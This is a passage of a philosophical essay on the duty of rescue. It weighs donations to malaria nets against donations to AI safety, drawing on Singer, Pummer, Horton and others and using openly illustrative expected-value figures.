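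Koltonski's model is a soldier whose country suffers an unjust invasion. The soldier may have a duty to leave his family and work to defend it. The invaders wrong him by forcing that duty on him, even before he has fought, but he can't cite this wrong as a reason to stay at home. Another example is a twenty-year-old who hopes to be a musician but becomes the only carer for a disabled sibling. Public services in Norway might let her continue her training, while in Alabama she might have to take a dull job to pay for the care. Koltonski thinks Alabama wrongs her by leaving her with so much to do, though she still has to look after her sibling.

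With world poverty, the donor's complaint is against the institutions that allow extreme need to persist. It sounds odd for rich people to call themselves victims of an international order that benefits them, but Koltonski answers that each of them bears only a very small part of the responsibility for its failures. The complaint is more natural when the danger comes from AI, because a limited number of companies are building the systems and governments could restrain them. If the failures of these companies and governments leave the donor with a duty to give away $200,000, she can say that they have taken part of her life from her. That gives governments a reason to regulate AI for the sake of the rescuers as well as the people in danger.

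Koltonski argues that the importance of living one's own life doesn't disprove the extreme duty, though he doesn't try to prove that the duty exists. His argument is a useful correction to the idea that an excessive demand must be a false one, but it doesn't justify a donor in stopping giving.

It also works best if better institutions could remove the demand. Good health systems could end most deaths from malaria, and good laws might make AI reasonably safe. But in Mogensen's model of saving, contemporaries are equally wealthy and no one has behaved badly, yet each generation still owes nearly everything to its successors. If future people count for that much, no reform would free the donor to live her own life, and it is hard to say who has wronged her.

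### How much can the field use?

AI safety may require less of people in practice than the size of the danger suggests, because a duty to give ends when more money would do no good. Ending extreme poverty would take hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Besides money, AI safety needs researchers, managers and worthwhile projects, which donors can't create quickly.

Suppose the first billion dollars cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, and each further billion achieves half as much as the one before. The donor's $200,000 saves an expected 1,600 people if it is part of the first billion, 800 in the second and 400 in the third. In the fourth it saves 200, so she may refuse if *M* is 10,000. After the first six billion, her gift would save 25 people, fewer than it would save through aid.

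Falling returns can limit what she owes even when future generations count, which no reasonable *M* could do. Her gift would at first save an expected two billion lives, but halving that number 24 times brings it below 200. On these invented figures, she would be free to refuse once the field had raised $24 billion. Real returns might fall more slowly, or rise for a while as the field trains more people. And even if AI safety has all the money it can use, work on preventing pandemics or nuclear war may not, so a donor who counts future people in full would have to consider those next.

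This limit protects a donor least when most others do nothing, because the field then stays short of money for longer.

A shortage of skilled people leaves most of us freer but restricts the few who have the talent to help. Someone with no talent for the research or for anything that supports it has no duty to move into the field, however many lives are at stake, because moving would achieve nothing. But suppose that a gifted mathematician's career in safety would save an expected 16,000 people, ten times as many as the donor's gift, and that by leaving mathematics he would lose a fifth of what his life is worth to him. With an *M* of 10,000 his limit is 2,000 lives, so he has a duty to move.

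But someone nearly as good might take the job if the mathematician turned it down. If he would do only a tenth more good than that person, his decision affects about 1,500 expected lives, and he may stay in mathematics. Having a rival makes it easier for him to refuse, whereas it made it harder for George, whose rival would have built better weapons. The mathematician loses this excuse only if nobody else can do the work.

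## If a donor can support only one cause, does the duty of rescue favour aid?

A donor may have given so much already that she is free to keep her next $5,000. But if she decides to give it away, the duty of rescue might still require her to choose malaria nets over AI safety, or the reverse.

### Two children and one pair of arms

The philosopher Joe Horton devised a case in which a building is about to collapse on two children. You can stay outside, or you can go in and save one child or both, but you will lose both arms if you go in. You may stay outside, because losing your arms is such a large sacrifice. But if you go in, it would be wrong to save only one child, since saving the other requires no further sacrifice.

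These two judgements are hard to combine. If doing nothing is permissible and saving only one child is wrong, someone who isn't going to save both should apparently save neither, letting a child die to avoid acting wrongly. Horton calls this the all or nothing problem. His solution is that a person who is willing to lose her arms to save one child ought, because of that willingness, to save both. If she won't save both, he thinks she ought at least to save one.

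Pummer gives a different solution in *All or Nothing, but If Not All, Next Best or Nothing* (2019). He agrees that saving only one child is wrong, but he thinks it can be conditionally permissible, meaning permissible given that the rescuer isn't going to save both. That rescuer may then save one child or neither. Both solutions avoid the absurd advice to leave both children in the building.

Horton used the problem to argue that people who give to charity ought to give where it does the most good, even if they needn't give at all. If one malaria programme saves a life for $5,000 and another saves one for $10,000, a woman who was free to keep her money may still do wrong by giving it to the second programme, though we shouldn't tell her to keep it instead.

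In the building, whoever saves both children saves the first child too, so he can save more people without sacrificing anyone. Two charities usually help different people, so if you choose one, some of the people the other would have saved will die. In Pummer's Pond v. Charity, you likewise choose between saving one stranger in a pond and saving two other people through a malaria charity. If he is right that you ought normally to save the two, a donor choosing between causes must usually choose the one that saves more people.

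### Which choice could be wrong?

If, for illustration, $1 billion of safety work cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, a $5,000 gift to that work has one chance in 200 million of preventing extinction. It saves 40 people in expectation, compared with one if the same gift goes to aid. If donors must always save the larger expected number, choosing aid is wrong.

But choosing aid is much less like leaving the second child in the building than it seems from those numbers. In Horton's case, the second child certainly dies because you leave her there. A donor who spends $5,000 on nets probably saves a child, and the same money given to AI safety would almost certainly have saved nobody. Pummer treats long shots like this as a possible exception to the duty to save the greater number, so even a donor who accepts his verdict about Pond v. Charity may be free to choose nets.

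It is easier to show that choosing AI safety could be wrong. Suppose the same billion dollars cuts the risk by only 0.0001 percentage points. The $5,000 then saves 0.04 lives in expectation, while aid saves more lives in expectation and is also more likely to save anyone at all. A donor who believes this, counts only people alive today and gives to AI safety because she finds it more interesting does something rather like saving one child when she could have saved two. But nobody can check these estimates, so we can't say the same of a donor who has thought about the matter and reached a higher figure.

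### Walking past the pond

Markoč (2020), in *Draining the pond*, argues that Singer's defence of aid is self-defeating. On this view, the claim that you must save the child in front of you, even if it ruins your shoes, conflicts with the claim that you must aid the poor whenever you can do so without a comparable sacrifice. Anyone who followed the second claim would let the nearby child drown whenever the price of the shoes could save more children elsewhere. Markoč accepts that Singer can defend aid on consequentialist grounds, but thinks Singer can't also rely on our ordinary judgement about the pond.

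How often the conflict arises depends on the price of saving a life. In 1997, Singer compared that price to the cost of a shirt or a night out. On those figures, the price of a good pair of shoes might pay for two rescues abroad, so the passer-by should leave the child and donate the money instead. At $5,000 a life, a $250 pair of shoes pays for only a twentieth of a rescue, so he should save the child. Leaving her could save more than two other people only if he were wearing something worth over $10,000.

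AI safety makes the conflict common again. If $1 billion saves eight million people in expectation, each expected life saved costs $125. The $250 price of the passer-by's shoes would then save two lives in expectation. A follower of Singer's principle who does not discount small chances should therefore let the child drown and send the money to a safety group, even though the donation would almost certainly save nobody.

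The same reasoning implies that every aid donation should go to AI safety instead. Someone who leaves the child in the pond because selling her watch could save three children from malaria has accepted that saving more people outweighs saving the child in front of her. She can hardly then refuse to leave those three children to save 120 expected lives by funding AI safety, unless something other than the numbers matters.

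Singer could answer that letting a child drown is a sacrifice of comparable moral importance, even when it saves two others. His principle then wouldn't require the passer-by to walk past the child. But it wouldn't require him to save her either, because that would mean giving up the other two. The principle would therefore permit either choice, and most people don't think the passer-by at the pond is free to choose.

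Or Singer could count leaving the child as wrong in itself, which his definition of a comparable sacrifice allows. He would then need to explain what is special about this child without appealing to distance, which he denies matters. Sinclair offers such an explanation. In his example, George, in New York, dials a wrong number and reaches Roman, a stranger in Massachusetts, who collapses during the call. If George didn't call an ambulance, he would do the same kind of wrong as the man at the pond. Sinclair thinks that someone who has grasped another person's plight and does nothing fails to recognise that the person matters.

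This gives the passer-by a reason to stay with the child even if his watch could save more people. It gives the typical donor much less reason to choose aid over AI safety, because she is no more vividly aware of a particular child's plight in Borno than of Maya's. But an aid worker who has spent a week in a malaria ward might reasonably feel that sending her money elsewhere would be abandoning the patients there.

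Pummer accepts a verdict that Singer's critics find embarrassing, leaving the child in the pond to support a charity instead, at least when the charity will almost certainly save two people. He doesn't rely on consequentialism, which he rejects because it leaves no room for moral permissions, as Igneski notes in her review of *The Rules of Rescue*. His view therefore challenges Markoč's claim that no sound argument leads from commonsense morality to principles like Singer's. Markoč could reply that an argument for leaving a child in a pond plainly contains a mistake. But Pummer treats long shots differently, so he can at least refuse to leave the child for a small chance of saving more people, whereas Singer's principle makes no exception for long shots.

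### Must help be as effective as possible?

One might also deny that Singer's argument ranks good causes. Nefsky and Tenenbaum (2024), in *Rescuing Ourselves from the Pond Analogy*, set out the factual premise he needs, which is that giving to an aid agency instead of buying oneself a pleasure or luxury prevents some suffering or death. Because this premise compares giving only with spending on oneself, a donor can't use it to choose between aid and another way of saving lives.

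Luczak (2025), in *Rethinking Singer*, makes a related complaint about validity. He finds that none of the versions of the argument Singer has published since 1972 establishes a duty to donate to aid agencies, because people can also prevent deaths by giving blood or bone marrow, volunteering, campaigning for better economic policies or working on climate change. To single out the agencies, Singer would need to add that we ought to help in the most effective way.

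Luczak rejects that addition. He imagines someone who believes that poverty results largely from injustice and wants to spend her limited time and money on reforming the institutions responsible. If she had to do whatever relieved the most suffering, she might have to abandon the commitments that make her who she is. He thinks it is enough if her help does some real good and she can justify it. His article is about the global poor, but an engineer who has spent her life making machines safe could offer a similar defence of giving her money to that cause.

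This is plausible when the options are roughly equal, but less so when one does far more good. If two people will die unless the reformer writes a cheque, and her campaign might save one, we can respect her choice to support the campaign. If a thousand will die, her attachment to the campaign is a poor excuse. Singer's strong principle implies that she should write the cheque in that case, without Luczak's extra premise, because one lost life is hardly comparable to a thousand. So Luczak's objection can't by itself defend choosing aid over a cause that is forty times as effective. It is more useful to a donor who also doubts that the other cause is that much more effective.

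### Does AI safety draw attention from present harms?

In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that the drama of existential risk diverts attention from harms AI is already doing, especially to disadvantaged people. They want people to take existential risk seriously alongside these harms and other dangers, such as drug-resistant infections.

Jecker and colleagues base part of their case on who is raising the alarm. AI companies profit from AI, so they have a conflict of interest when they guide the debate about its ethics. They cite a Stanford report which found that authors with ties to industry published 71 per cent more on AI ethics than academics did. Jecker and colleagues also worry that a frightening story gets too much weight when nobody can check it against accident statistics, and that longtermism gives people a reason to neglect the poor. They quote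 the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?"

The conflict of interest is a good reason to discount what executives say about their own products. But executives also gain by telling the public that their products are safe, so we can't infer from their interests whether the risk is high or low. Jecker and colleagues also point out that if AI wipes out humanity, the people who would have been born later aren't wronged by never existing. That is a strong reply to someone who relies on future generations, but it doesn't apply to Maya, who would be killed.

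Whether one cause draws money from the other is an empirical question. Coefficient Giving was expanding its work on AI when it made its large new commitment to GiveWell's recommendations. Aid might have received even more without the spending on AI safety, but both budgets can grow at once. Attention to catastrophic risks may not reduce attention to other problems either, since a law that makes companies test their AI systems could uncover biased hiring programs as well as dangerous systems.

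If a donor can support only one cause, whatever she gives to AI safety can't buy nets, and the reverse is also true. The complaint that AI safety diverts money from aid therefore favours aid only if present victims have a stronger claim. The best argument that they do is the one from probability, since her money is likely to reach someone who needs it now. That argument is stronger for malaria patients than for most victims of present AI harms. A woman who is wrongly refused a loan by a faulty program has suffered an injustice and has a claim against the bank, but she doesn't need rescuing in the way a drowning child does.

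### Reasons other than rescue

Apart from rescuing strangers, the most obvious reason people have to prevent an AI catastrophe is that they would die in it too. But this self-interest gives a private donor almost no reason to donate. On the illustrative figures, her $5,000 cuts her own risk of dying by one in 200 million, far less than replacing her worn tyres would. American government agencies value preventing one expected death at roughly $10 million, and at that rate the benefit to her is worth five cents.

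The calculation changes if everybody pays. A tax of about $3 on each of 340 million Americans would raise $1 billion. If the money cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points, each person would get a benefit worth $10,000 at the same rate. Self-interest therefore gives her a strong reason to support the tax but hardly any reason to make the donation.

Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without appealing to longtermism. The case doesn't need optimistic assumptions about what the spending achieves. Even if $1 billion cut the risk by only 0.0001 percentage points, it would save 340 Americans in expectation, worth $3.4 billion at the official rate of $10 million per life.

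A strong case for public spending on the project doesn't make it a good use of a donor's money. The same cut would save an expected 8,000 people worldwide, whereas $1 billion of aid would save 200,000. The project is easily worth funding for a government that will pay $10 million to save one of its own citizens, but a donor can save a foreign child for $5,000.

Citizens may also owe each other protection from common dangers, the kind they provide when they pay for an army or flood defences. This duty is perhaps strongest in the countries where AI companies are based, because voters there can influence the laws that bind those companies. It can require a person to pay her taxes, obey safety rules at work and vote with the danger in mind. If her government does nothing, the duty might require her to join a campaign or pay the few dollars that a fair tax would have taken. She can do all this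 and still spend nearly all of her $5,000 on nets.

### What should Ruth do with $5,000?

Ruth earns $60,000 a year and has $5,000 left over from a bonus. She has given nothing to charity this year and was thinking of buying a new kitchen. She believes the money would save one life if she spent it on nets. She finds the 0.1-point estimate for AI safety plausible, though she wouldn't be surprised if it were a hundred times too high.

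A strict follower of Singer would tell Ruth to give away all $5,000 rather than spend it on her kitchen. If he gives small chances their full weight, he would send the money to AI safety as long as her best estimate, after allowing for her doubts, is more than a fortieth of her original figure. He wouldn't split it, because $5,000 is too little to change what the next dollar achieves in either field, so every dollar moved to the weaker cause would lower the expected number of lives saved. If he thinks the principle covers only what Ruth can actually prevent, he would choose nets. In either case, he would later ask her to give from her salary too. Singer himself would probably encourage her to help the poor.

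A follower of Pummer would first ask what Ruth has already done. According to Sinclair, Pummer thinks that a significant proportion of us must spend at least a tenth of our time and money helping others, and that people who do only this minimum must spend it as cost-effectively as they can. A tenth of Ruth's income is $6,000. If she is one of these people, the whole $5,000 is part of what she owes, so she may not spend it on the kitchen yet. She also may not give it to a malaria programme that needs $10,000 to save a life. But she may choose nets over AI safety, because her chance of preventing a catastrophe is so small. She may also choose AI safety if she honestly expects it to save more people. If she had already given away a large part of her income for twenty years, she could perhaps buy the kitchen.

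On the fair-share view, Ruth would owe much less. Using the earlier figures, if all affluent people did their part, her share would be about $300 a year towards ending extreme poverty and $10 towards AI safety. Murphy's limit applies to her total sacrifice, so she should put the whole $310 wherever it helps most. Spent on nets, it has about a 6 per cent chance of saving a child. If ending poverty costs five times as much, her total share rises to $1,510. On this view, she may spend the rest of the bonus on the kitchen, no matter how many of her neighbours have given nothing.
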